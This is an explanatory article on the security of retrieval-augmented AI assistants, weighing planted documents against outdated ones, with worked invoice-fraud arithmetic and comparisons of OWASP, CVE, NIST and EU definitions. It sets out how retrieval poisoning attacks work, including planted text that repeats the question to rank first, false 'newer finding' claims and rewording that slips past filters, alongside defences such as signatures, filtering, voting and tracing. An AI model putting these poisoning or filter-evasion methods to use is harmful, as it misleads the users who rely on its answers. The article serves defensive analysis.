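The checks must also run before the text reaches the model, because a model may ignore a warning that a program would enforce. *TRAP* (2026) tested an AI agent by giving it an old result from an earlier task as if it were new. With no information about the result's age, the agent acted on it in all ten trials. Labels showing that the result was very old prevented this in only four of ten. The end dates that Ahmed and colleagues added to outdated documents worked far better, possibly because they showed explicitly that the advice no longer applied.

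*ContextNest* (2026) applies similar protections to company documents. Its threat model includes an attacker who can't change documents but can make an assistant read an old version. The system provides the latest published version by default and records which version the assistant used, so an investigator can later find out if it was outdated.

The developers tested their system on 30 questions whose answers differed between old and current documents. It answered 97% correctly. An ordinary keyword search answered 93% correctly with the old versions in its index and 90% without them. Each of these differences amounts to about one question, so the test gives little evidence of how much harm the old versions do. In one clear case, the assistant confidently described an error format that the company had abandoned. The old versions had been left in the index, so the test did not involve an attacker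 bringing them back. Rollback and freeze attacks are well established for software, and similar attacks on retrieval stores are plausible but not yet established.

### Fraud that plants nothing

The simplest way to exploit outdated data requires no change to the data. A fraudster who knows that the assistant still gives the single-approval limit as $10,000 can send the company fake invoices for $9,000. An employee asks whether one approval is enough, the assistant answers yes, and the second approver never sees the invoice.

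Suppose each approver independently spots a fake invoice 60% of the time. A $9,000 invoice gets past one approver with probability 0.4, and past two with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The fraudster's expected gain per invoice is $3,600 under the outdated limit and $1,440 under the current one. If the assistant gave the right limit, the fraudster could still avoid the second approver by asking for $1,900, but the expected gain would be only $760.

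The fraudster has to know that the limit has changed and that the assistant still uses the old one. An employee can find out by asking the assistant, and could tell an accomplice outside the company. A former employee may remember the old limit and guess. A complete outsider could send invoices of different sizes and see which ones the company pays quickly, though each attempt risks discovery.

This fraud is plausible but undocumented, and it doesn't depend on AI, since an outdated staff handbook could create the same opening. But employees with different editions of a handbook may disagree and check with finance, while an assistant can give everyone the same wrong answer. A dishonest employee can also use the assistant to confirm that the error is still there on the morning the invoice goes out.

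Attackers could exploit the predictable choices of coding assistants in a similar way. The tests of library versions showed that different models often choose the same old releases, many of which have publicly known flaws. An attacker targeting programs written with AI can therefore guess which flaws to try first, without poisoning any training data.

Checks for tampering wouldn't detect the invoice fraud, because nobody has tampered with anything. The log would show an employee asking an ordinary question and the assistant fetching a genuine policy. To connect the assistant's answer with the stolen money, an investigator would have to notice that the policy was out of date on the day the company paid.

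## Defences, and why one that stops poisoning can favour old data

Most defences against poisoning are designed to catch text that disagrees with the rest of the store or comes from an unexpected place. When management lowers the payment limit from $10,000 to $2,000, the correct policy at first fits that description, because the new figure is in a single document saved that morning and the old one is in many files. A company therefore has to check how each defence handles both planted and outdated data, because some handle one well and the other badly.

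### Write permissions

Planted documents are easiest to stop before they enter the retrieval store, but researchers have mostly worked on defences for later stages. Xu and colleagues' survey found that 42 of 64 attack studies begin by planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of 56 defence studies deal mainly with the store's integrity, the provenance of its contents or cleaning it up. Another 33 act during or after retrieval, when the planted text is already in the index.

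Suppose an assistant indexes a shared drive where 400 employees can save files. If finance moves the payment rules to a folder that only three people can edit, and the assistant answers payment questions only from that folder, a dishonest employee in another department can no longer change the payment limit the assistant gives by saving a note on the drive.

Tighter permissions don't fix the old policy and may keep it in place longer. If the company cuts the number of editors from 400 to three, someone who spots the outdated figure has to report it and wait instead of correcting it directly. The company could let anyone flag a document as possibly outdated while only finance can change it. A flag should add a warning but leave the document visible, because otherwise an attacker could block an answer by flagging the policy it relies on.

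### Signatures and provenance

Permissions fail if someone steals an administrator's password and writes to the store directly. Digital signatures can expose such changes. A signature is a code that the holder of a secret key calculates from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the text and whether it has changed since. For training data, NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend signing the original version and having whoever revises it sign the revision. They also recommend a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can secretly alter the history. Both measures would suit a retrieval store too.

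A signature check rejects a forged policy note unless the forger has finance's key. As with software updates, it still accepts the old policy, because a valid signature proves where a document came from but not that it is current or true. The agencies make the point about truth when discussing content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits.

The system should check signatures again just before it builds the prompt, because passages can be altered after indexing. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an attacker who edits the document store in place or rewrites passages after the system has retrieved them, for instance in a compromised cache. An indexing job that checks each signature only when it first reads the file would miss these changes. A signature on the whole file can't verify a single passage, so the indexing job has to sign each passage or its hash separately.

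Xu and colleagues also list a method called Proof-Carrying Answers, which extends cryptographic provenance from the evidence to the answer. With such a method, an employee could verify that "$10,000" came from a genuine finance policy. If the policy is out of date, the proof will make the wrong answer more convincing.

### Owners and expiry dates

Signatures can't help when a rule changes and nobody edits the file. To catch these cases, the company needs a named owner for each document and a date by which the owner must confirm or withdraw it. If rules change at random times, an overlooked change goes unnoticed for half the interval between reviews on average, which is six months with yearly reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Quarterly reviews of 500 policies would mean 2,000 reviews a year, so most companies would probably reserve them for policies on matters such as payment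 limits and bank details.

Owners will miss some of these dates. It is usually better to keep an overdue document and have the assistant say that the document's review is overdue and name its owner, so that an employee with a $6,000 invoice knows whom to ask.

Expiry dates are a weak defence against planted documents because a forger can choose a distant date. The forgery may eventually come to light when the supposed owner gets a reminder to review a document they have never seen, but by then the forger may have had months to exploit it.

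Provenance and expiry also conflict slightly. A ledger that nobody can rewrite keeps every old version, and the agencies concede that "there may be a need to delete older material". *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests marking superseded facts as inactive, or ranking them lower, while preserving their provenance. In its experiments, obsolete facts caused errors even when the prompt also contained the correction. The researchers gave two Qwen models a prompt containing a corrected fact, then replaced an unrelated statement with the obsolete version of that fact. Both models became less accurate, and every answer that went from right to wrong gave the old value. The test was synthetic and covered only two models, but the prompts were equally long, so extra length can't explain the result.

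### Filtering the fetched passages

A filter between the retriever and the model can remove suspicious passages without any change to the store. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks:

- A cluster check embeds the fetched passages again with a different model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- A wording check drops any passage whose opening closely matches the question, as the opening of a PoisonedRAG text does.
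- A knowledge check has a language model answer the question from its training, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a genuine update.

The tests of the filter used 100 questions from each of three standard sets, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. The results below use only the cluster and wording checks.

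| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attacked and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

Most of this protection came from the wording check, which by itself cut the success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. But this check is easy to evade. When the attacker reworded the question inside the planted texts, nearly all of those texts still reached the top 50, and the attack succeeded on 32% of the questions despite both checks, compared with 45% without a filter. Adding the knowledge check reduced the success rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues have not tested an attacker who knows which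 embedding model the cluster check uses.

The knowledge check can't protect facts the model never learned. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it made no judgement and kept every passage, although the other checks removed all the planted ones. It would probably also keep every passage about a private payment limit. A model fine-tuned on old help-desk replies might do worse, because it would have learned the $10,000 limit and the check would treat the new policy as the contradiction. The exception for genuine updates should save the new policy, but it could also let through CorruptRAG's planted texts, which look like updates.

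The cluster check has its own problem with old data. Two versions of a policy that differ in only one figure usually fall into the same group, so the filter keeps both. If finance rewrote the policy when it changed the limit, the old copies may form the largest group, and the filter would discard the new version.

Other filters have similar limits. The earlier TrustRAG let 2%, 11% and 20% of the attacks succeed on the same three question sets. With its optional language-model check on, it did about as well as TRIS against attackers who adapt, in a test of only 30 questions. Yang and colleagues' reranker cut the success rate of a simple prompt injection from 67.2% to 2.4%, but their own poisoning attack got past it much more often. Xu and colleagues observe that many filters assume planted text looks abnormal, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the store. They add that few studies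 test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

### Answering from each passage separately

A different approach is to accept that some passages may be false and limit each one's influence on the answer. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and the model answers the question separately from each one. Eight of the answers are "$2,000", one is "$10,000" and one is "I don't know". The system gives the most common answer, "$2,000", which leads by seven votes.

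An attacker who replaces one of the eight passages with a forgery takes a vote from "$2,000" and can give it to "$10,000", so each replacement shifts the lead by at most 2. After *r* replacements,

remaining lead ≥ 7 − 2*r*

"$2,000" still wins by 5 votes to 4 if three passages are replaced, but loses by 4 to 5 if four are. The winner is safe if its lead is greater than twice the number of replaced passages. This holds whatever the forged passages contain, including injected instructions, because each passage can affect only its own vote. A filter can't guarantee this, because an attacker may find wording that its designers didn't expect.

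Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "$2,000" and "the limit is two thousand dollars" look different. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, solved this with a method called RobustRAG. One version extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without access to the passages. In their tests on short questions, a keyword had to appear in at least

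min(0.2 × number of usable answers, 3)

answers, which is two if all ten passages produce an answer. A single forged passage therefore can't introduce a false figure that no other passage contains. Another version builds the answer token by token, adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each passage alone. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one passage has limited influence on the total.

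Xiang and colleagues could then calculate, for each question, whether any possible text in one of ten passages could make the answer wrong. They tested 100 questions from each set, using passages from Google Search. They proved that the answer would stay correct for 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of the questions with short written answers. These percentages are lower bounds, and the method did better against real attacks. Those attacks succeeded on at most 15% of the short-answer questions, compared with up to 97% without the defence. The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

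The guarantee shrinks as more passages are corrupted, and disappears when half are. It also requires several good passages because, according to Xiang and colleagues, a correct answer is only possible if the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones. If only one policy document states a company's payment limit, one forged note is enough to create a tie. Isolating passages suits questions that a single passage can answer, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that require combining several passages to future work.

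*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses less information because the final prompt contains whole passages. The model again answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradiction. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and passes only those to the model. With 20 passages, it checks about a million sets, which takes milliseconds. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages.

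With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG answered 66.0% of Natural Questions correctly and RobustRAG answered 60.4%. With an injected instruction in the top passage, the figures were 59.6% and 57.6%, and an undefended system fell to 31.2%. The difference was larger for written biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and RobustRAG scored 61. If the contradiction test never made a mistake, ReliabilityRAG would keep all the unpoisoned passages and no others, as long as the unpoisoned passages were the majority. With an imperfect test, the proof covers attacks on at most a fifth of the passages, and the protection is only probable.

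Shen and colleagues assume that high-ranked passages are harder to corrupt. This is reasonable for web search, because search companies have fought manipulation for two decades, but it is a poor assumption for a company's retrieval store, where a PoisonedRAG text can rank at the top just by repeating the question.

Newer methods still depend on the majority of passages. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the embeddings of groups of passages and picks a centre that covers most of them. In one test with this defence, PoisonedRAG attacks succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 62% of the questions correctly. *RAGSentinel* (2026) similarly estimates the point on which the unpoisoned majority agrees.

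### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a false document gets through the defences, a log of fetched passages narrows the search for it, perhaps to ten passages. RAGForensics, one of the tracing methods in the survey by Xu and colleagues, then uses a language model to identify the passages responsible. It starts from a known wrong answer, so a user has to suspect the answer first.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which runs before the model answers. For each token in a passage, it calculates

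influence = ‖∇ log *P*("Yes, the answer is:" | passage)‖

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which measures how much the probability would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. TRACE collects the most influential words in each passage and checks whether the same ones recur across several passages. If they do, it repeats the calculation with those words as the target and raises an alarm if influential words still recur. In a PoisonedRAG attack, the recurring words are often the attacker's false answer, so the administrator knows what to search for.

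At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected the attack for 95% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and question set, while RAGForensics detected it for 85% to 99%. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question and RAGForensics about 9. A more balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of clean questions, but the false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three unpoisoned passages supported the correct answer. That figure comes from only 17 questions, but the increase makes sense because TRACE measures agreement between passages, whether or not they are poisoned. Several copies of a policy could therefore set it off, whether the policy is old or new. A single planted document probably wouldn't, since the same words have to recur in at least three passages.

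Tracing an outdated answer requires different information. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* recommends recording whether the system fetched the current policy, the old one or both, and which one the model used. If the current policy is missing from the log, the fault is in the source, the index or the retriever. If both are there and the model used the old one, improving the search won't help, so the administrator should withdraw the old policy or mark it as outdated.

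### Removal and a rebuilt index

Deleting a passage is quicker than repairing a trained model, but the administrator has to delete the source file first, or the next indexing run will bring the passage back. The administrator then deletes the indexed passages and any saved answers and assistant memories based on them. After that, the administrator can ask the question again in several wordings and check the log.

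Removal is one of the few defences that work equally well against planted and outdated text. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed a current document in 97% to 100% of trials when they didn't also receive an outdated one. The company can keep the old policy for auditors in a separate archive that the assistant searches only for questions about the past.

When finance replaces a policy, there is a case for deleting the old passages before adding the new ones. The assistant will briefly have no payment limit to give, so some employees will have to ask finance. Adding the new passages first leaves both limits in the store until the old ones are deleted, and someone may pay an invoice using the old limit.

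A full rebuild creates a new index from approved sources to replace the old one. This removes passages nobody knew about, such as leftovers from deleted files. But it copies whatever is still in the folders, including a forged note nobody has found. It can also reset the files' dates, as a move to a new drive can. Restoring the index from a backup is faster, but the backup may contain the forgery or the $10,000 limit.

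### Seven old copies against three new ones

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages a week after the limit changes. Seven give the old limit of $10,000, and three give the new limit of $2,000. A majority vote gives the wrong answer with a lead of four votes, even though nobody has attacked the company.

By the earlier formula, this lead survives one replaced passage. The voting guarantee therefore protects the outdated limit from corrections as well as attacks, because both replace passages. If finance corrects one of the seven old passages, the old limit still wins by 6 votes to 4. Correcting a second produces a tie, and only the third correction changes the answer.

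ReliabilityRAG would do no better here, because the seven old passages agree with one another and so form the largest consistent set. The system would discard all three correct passages. It favours higher-ranked passages only to break ties. The keyword version of RobustRAG would keep both figures, since each appears in at least two answers, and the model would have to choose between them without seeing the passages. The main experiments on these methods tested planted text, not a rule change, so these outcomes are inferred from how the methods work.

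A preference for recent documents solves this problem, because the three new passages have the latest date. It also means that a planted document with today's date beats every genuine one. *KEPo* (2026), like CorruptRAG, presents a falsehood as a newer finding that overturns earlier knowledge. The reranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested shows how much a forger could gain:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text states that it replaces something

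Anyone can claim that a document replaces an earlier one, and in this formula the claim counts as much as an extra 0.2 of similarity. When the researchers gave the documents wrong dates, the reranker never selected the current one in any of the four subjects tested, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. That is sensible for security, but it leaves RobustRAG with no way to prefer a new rule.

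The table shows how four ways of choosing a passage work in an attack and after a legitimate rule change. It assumes the forger doesn't have finance's key.

| How the system chooses | Nine current copies and one forgery with the latest date | Seven old copies and three current ones |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes | Current limit | Old limit |
| Latest date | Forged limit | Current limit |
| Any passage with finance's signature | Current limit | Either |
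| Finance's signature and the current version number | Current limit | Current limit |

### An authoritative source with a signed version number

To get the result in the last row, the company must choose an authoritative source for each important subject. For payment limits, this could be a register that finance controls. Finance signs each policy together with its version number and start date, and also signs a list of the versions currently in force, as software publishers do for updates.

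Suppose the retriever returns seven passages from version 7, three from version 8 and one from a forged "version 9". The system first drops the forgery because it lacks finance's signature, then drops version 7 because it isn't on the list. Only version 8 remains, so the system doesn't need a vote, even though most of the passages came from version 7. The version number shows which version is newer, as a date would, but the objection to timestamps doesn't apply because an attacker can't change the number without invalidating the signature.

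This arrangement takes work, and it covers only the subjects someone has assigned to a source. The system also has to recognise that a question belongs to one of those subjects. If an employee asks who has to "sign off" an invoice and the system doesn't connect this with payment limits, it will fall back on an ordinary search and may find the old figure in an email.

Many questions have no authoritative source, such as whether a supplier has a reputation for late deliveries. Voting is still useful for these, preferably with one vote per independent origin rather than per passage. Seven copies of one old report then count once, and so do five forged notes from the same account. The company can also give some sources more weight. ReliabilityRAG has a version for large numbers of passages that repeatedly samples a few of them in proportion to their weights. If three passages from a trusted source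 have a weight of 5 each and seven others have a weight of 1 each, the trusted ones account for 15/22, or 68%, of the draws. A forgery in the trusted source would gain the same advantage, so the benefit of weighting depends on how well the company controls who can write to that source.

Signed versions don't help if finance never publishes the new limit, so owners still have to review their documents. Signing also fails if someone steals finance's key and publishes a false version 9. Requiring a second person's signature makes this attack harder but delays the correction when finance discovers an error.

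## The dispute over whether outdated data is a vulnerability

Suppose an employee reports that the assistant still gives the payment limit as $10,000. If the company treats this as a vulnerability, the security team investigates it, usually to a deadline, but if it's treated as a mistake in a document, finance corrects the file when someone has time. Published guidance supports both choices, partly because it uses words such as "poisoning" and "integrity" in different senses.

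### OWASP's lists

OWASP takes a broad view in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. In the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, it states that data poisoning can happen unintentionally. The entry also includes conflicts between data sources, and models that can't replace old knowledge from training with new data from retrieval. A model that answers "$10,000" after reading the new policy therefore has a fault that OWASP lists as a security risk, although nobody attacked it. SC Media, in an article from a partnership with OWASP, describes the result of such conflicts as "inaccurate or outdated information".

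The same entry also covers a chatbot that becomes less sympathetic once it uses retrieval, and answers a worried student with dry advice about repaying debt. That is hard to see as a security problem. The entry seems to collect whatever can go wrong with retrieval, which is useful to developers but weak evidence that OWASP considered whether each fault is a vulnerability. An earlier proposal on OWASP's public issue list, from April 2024, described a deliberate attack in which someone poisons a RAG system with "glitch tokens" (odd strings that disrupt a model) to stop it working.

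A separate OWASP entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, describes false but credible output as a "core vulnerability". In one of its scenarios, attackers find out which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under those names. In another, a company's medical chatbot isn't accurate enough, so patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP calls this a breakdown of safety and security that didn't require a malicious attacker.

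OWASP also cites a case in which a customer successfully sued Air Canada over wrong information from its chatbot. The Canadian tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a claim about careless advice, so the customer didn't have to show that the chatbot was insecure. The case is good evidence that wrong answers cost money, but it doesn't help decide whether they are vulnerabilities.

OWASP (2026) published a new list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in the ranking, and OWASP now recommends basing answers on authoritative and current sources. An assistant that relies on an outdated policy does not follow that recommendation.

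*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, explains the change in rank. OWASP had previously relied on a vote among practitioners. This time it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list.

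If OWASP ranked entries by a weighted average of their positions, an entry that came ninth in the vote and first in the records would average 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, compared with 5 under equal weights. Invicti considers the move to seventh place probably too cautious, because models increasingly act on their own answers. For example, an assistant that approves invoices itself would apply the old limit without an employee who might question it.

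The incident figures are weaker evidence about outdated documents. Misinformation also includes invented facts and errors caused by ambiguous prompts or biased data, so it could rank high even if few incidents involved old data. The number of recorded incidents also depends on what people choose to report. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, but OWASP kept it first. It argued that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that incident counts don't measure danger directly.

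### Data drift in the agencies' guidance

In their May 2025 guidance, NSA, CISA and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also treat data drift, which needs no attacker, as a data security risk. They list it as one of three main risk areas, alongside the data supply chain and maliciously modified data. Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of a working system's inputs, so that those inputs differ more and more from the system's training data.

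The agencies give three kinds of cause for drift. A data source may switch from miles to kilometres. An antivirus model may encounter a new type of malware. Or a merger may change which employees open which files, and a monitoring system may wrongly flag the new pattern as an attack. They call the decline that drift causes "natural and expected", but warn that it can grow into a substantial loss of accuracy and integrity.

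Drift doesn't fit the same guidance's definition of data security, which the agencies take from the US intelligence community. That definition covers protection against unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification and destruction, but a merger between two companies can cause drift without anyone doing anything unauthorised. The agencies may have included drift because operators have to distinguish it from poisoning, a distinction the agencies call crucial.

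An outdated policy isn't quite data drift either. After management lowers the payment limit, the correct answer changes, but employees keep asking the same question in the same words, so the input doesn't. The merger is the closest of the agencies' examples because it changes what the same input means.

The agencies suggest that a gradual decline in performance is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one is more likely to be poisoning. This test may work for a model that processes a steady stream of measurements, but it would mislead the company with the payment rule. If the new limit applies from 1 March, the answer "$10,000" goes from always right to always wrong that day, although nobody has attacked the system. An attacker who alters one document a week could instead cause a gradual decline, and a backdoor might cause no measurable decline.

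Some of the agencies' advice also works better for accidents than for attacks. They recommend adding clean training data to outnumber poisoned samples when those samples are few. As the fine-tuning experiments showed, clean examples dilute accidental errors but do little against a backdoor, and can even strengthen it. Guidance that covers both accidents and attacks therefore has to specify which of the two each remedy addresses.

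### Definitions that leave it out

Rich Harang works on the security of language models and contributed to an earlier OWASP list. In a critique of the 2025 edition, *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, Harang (2025) considers misinformation "not really strictly a security issue". Harang thinks developers should know about it and warn their users, but doesn't think it belongs on a list of security risks.

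Harang would also divide the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses among prompt injection, excessive agency (giving a system more power than it needs) and the supply chain. A genuine policy that has gone out of date does not obviously fit any of these categories. Harang does not discuss such policies, but the proposed division would probably remove them from the list.

Harang also objects to the priorities in OWASP's 2025 entry on data and model poisoning. The entry recommended tracking versions of the training data but did not mention access control, which Harang considers the most important protection. Cleaning a dataset achieves little if someone can contaminate it again. Yet the entry included retrieval as a remedy for hallucinations. This is consistent with the worry that a broad list crowds out basic measures, although one omission can't establish that breadth was the cause.

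NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, updated in 2025, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A policy can go out of date without an attacker, so the taxonomy has no category for it. This omission reflects the document's subject and doesn't mean that NIST considers old data harmless. NIST covers accuracy and reliability separately, in its risk framework.

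The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, allow for accidents but require an exploitable weakness with a security impact. The older *CVE Counting Rules* used a series of questions. One version included a question about negative impact, such as letting an attacker run code, gain privileges or information, or make a service unavailable. Another included a question about whether there was evidence of a mistake or design oversight in software that violates the system's security policy. Answering "no" ended the process, but a report could continue to the next question if the answer was "not sure".

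An old payment policy would probably fail both versions, because the software correctly indexes and retrieves what finance saved. An indexing job that keeps showing a confidential file after the owner has withdrawn access could pass both. NIST, on its vulnerability database website, adds that the vendor or maintainer must acknowledge a negative impact on security. This requirement suits a product whose many customers all need to hear about the same flaw. A payment policy in one company's folder has no vendor and no other customers to warn.

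Under the CVE rules, malice alone doesn't make something a vulnerability either. *The CVE program's new rules*, an analysis by the code-security company Semgrep, quotes the 2024 version, under which a general-purpose malicious program must not count as a vulnerability, but a product that someone has modified to include a backdoor may. By the same reasoning, a forged payment note isn't itself a vulnerability, and the weakness is the folder where the forger was able to save it.

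Semgrep also notes that the CVE Program treats "vulnerability" as a term it can adapt, and now intends it to cover insecure cloud settings. In *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the program's podcast We Speak CVE, board members describe CVE assignment as technology-neutral, including for AI. The definition could therefore widen again, but a wrong answer won't qualify as a vulnerability merely because an AI system produced it.

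Companies that pay outsiders to report bugs have made a similar distinction. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme in 2023, its terms excluded the content of model responses unless the reporter could show a verifiable security impact on an OpenAI service. Under such terms, a researcher may earn a reward for using a chatbot to open another customer's files, but not for getting it to quote last year's price. A practical reason for this rule is that anyone can get a language model to produce large numbers of wrong answers.

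### How European law separates them

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but addresses errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and lists data poisoning as one such attack.

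If a recruitment assistant rejects applicants because it relies on an old list of accepted qualifications, the fault fits most naturally under paragraph 4, but paragraph 5 applies if a competitor planted the list. The provider has duties in both cases, so it gains little by arguing that the fault belongs under the other paragraph. The payment assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, but the same arrangement would work as an internal policy.

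The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also separates keeping data current from keeping it secure. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A different principle in the same article, "integrity and confidentiality", requires appropriate security, including protection against accidental loss, destruction or damage as well as unauthorised use.

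The GDPR doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. It requires an organisation to correct an employee's old address, but places that duty under its accuracy principle, which favours the narrower view of security. However, its security principle covers accidents, so it doesn't support the view that security always requires an adversary.

### Whether integrity means unaltered or still correct

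Nobody altered the text of the old payment policy, so it still has integrity under the US federal definition, which concerns improper changes to information. If integrity also requires information to remain correct, the policy lost it on 1 March.

The broader meaning has a long history in business computing. In a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses are mainly concerned with preventing fraud and error. They counted external consistency, the match between a record and the thing it represents, as part of integrity. A computer usually can't check this match itself, so companies divide a task such as buying goods among several people. One orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises the payment. The second approval for large payments is the same kind of control, and the outdated limit disables it.

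Some writers have extended the word "poisoning" in a similar way. Rajendran (2026), in *The “Context Poisoning” Crisis*, describes a trial of a RAG system in which two policies changed within three weeks of indexing. The store kept returning the old versions, and nobody noticed until a test answer contradicted a current FAQ. Rajendran calls this context poisoning, although no one planted anything, and argues that it makes data integrity audits harder to pass. But Rajendran also concludes that content accuracy is a matter of metadata governance, "not a security problem".

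The narrower meaning of integrity is more useful in practice. A program can detect that someone has altered a file, but it can't detect that the payment limit has changed unless somebody at finance records the change. If "integrity" covers both, a company that has bought tools to protect integrity may wrongly believe that its answers are current. Clark and Wilson's external consistency still matters, but "accuracy" is a clearer name for it in a document store.

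An index that no longer matches its source falls between the two meanings. Nobody has altered the indexed copy improperly, but a program can detect the error by comparing the copy with the original. The company can therefore monitor the index much as it monitors for tampering, whereas recognizing an outdated source requires someone who knows the rule.

### Whether harm is enough

The outdated passages in the HoH benchmark led models to give many more harmful answers, with no attacker involved. An outdated dose is just as dangerous to a patient when nobody intended the error. If the purpose of security is to prevent harm, excluding such cases seems arbitrary.

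But an attacker changes how much harm a fault is likely to do, because accidents are scattered and fraud is aimed at the weak point. Suppose 100 genuine invoices a month fall between the new limit and the old one, and one of them contains an accidental overcharge of $500. As in the earlier example, each approver independently spots a bad invoice 60% of the time. Missing out the second approver matters only if the first overlooks the overcharge and the second would have caught it. The expected monthly loss from the outdated limit is therefore

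1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × $500 = $120

Now suppose a fraudster learns about the outdated limit and sends ten fake invoices for $9,000 each in one month. The additional expected loss is

10 × 0.4 × 0.6 × $9,000 = $21,600

The assistant gives the same wrong answer in both cases, but the loss from fraud is 180 times as large. If such a fraudster appears once every 180 months, or 15 years, fraud and honest overcharging cost the company the same amount over the long run. If one appears more often, fraud costs more. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why years of small losses are poor evidence that a fault will stay harmless once someone learns how to exploit it.

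An outdated drug dose in a hospital's AI assistant, by contrast, could injure many patients without anyone gaining from it. How much harm a fault does is therefore a separate question from whether someone can exploit it, and a company needs to answer both.

### What the label does to a security team's work

Calling a fault a vulnerability can get it fixed sooner. Security teams often have deadlines, staff on call and the authority to take a system offline, while the person who maintains the policy folder may have none of these. Security practice also offers useful methods. Rajendran proposes that a system should check the source and freshness of each fetched passage before trusting it. If the source has changed since indexing, the system should quarantine the passage, then find and review any decisions that relied on it. At the company with the payment rule, this would mean looking up every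 invoice that employees paid with one approval after 1 March, which few people would think to do if they were just correcting a typing error in a document.

The disadvantage is the number of cases. In the earlier example of a company that re-indexes every 30 days, about 14% of the indexed documents are out of date on average. In a store of 500 documents, that is 70 at any one time. A security team that can investigate five reports a week would need 14 weeks to get through them. By then, the regular indexing job would have corrected those 70, and other documents would have gone out of date. Meanwhile, a more serious report, such as one that the assistant shows salaries to the wrong people, might have to wait.

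The team could sort the reports by severity first, as most teams do, but someone would still have to read and judge each one. Severity is hard to agree on even for clear vulnerabilities, as the different scores for EchoLeak showed. It would take less work to re-index more often and keep reports that only concern a document's age out of the queue.

### Who can fix the fault

A security team can find out who has write access to a folder, why the index still contains a deleted file, and whether the copied access lists are current. It would have to ask finance whether the payment limit is $2,000 or $10,000. Making the team solely responsible for outdated policies would mostly add a step before the question reached someone who could answer it.

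When sorting reports, mistaking a forged policy for an outdated one can do more harm than the reverse. A security team that receives a genuine but outdated policy may waste a morning looking for an intruder. If finance receives a forged policy and assumes it is an old one, someone will delete the file and consider the matter closed, leaving the forger free to try again. When the cause is unknown, it is therefore worth checking the document's author, date and editing history before deciding who should handle it, which takes minutes if the company has kept that information.

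Both teams can use many of the same tools. Trail of Bits recommends tools for auditing the contents of a retrieval store mainly as a defence against poisoning, but notes that they also help with debugging and evaluation. Finance could use them to find every indexed passage that mentions $10,000.

### A working test

A company can decide who should handle a fault without first settling what "vulnerability" means. It needs to ask two questions:

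- Can someone deliberately cause, prolong or profit from the fault?
- Does the fault break a permission or a security control?

If the answer to either question is yes, the security team should investigate with the content's owner. Otherwise, the owner can correct the fault as a quality issue.

Freeze and rollback attacks cause or prolong outdated answers. Someone who attempts neither may still profit from outdated answers by sending fake invoices. The question about permissions covers accidents that nobody plans to exploit, such as an assistant showing salaries to an employee who has left the payroll department.

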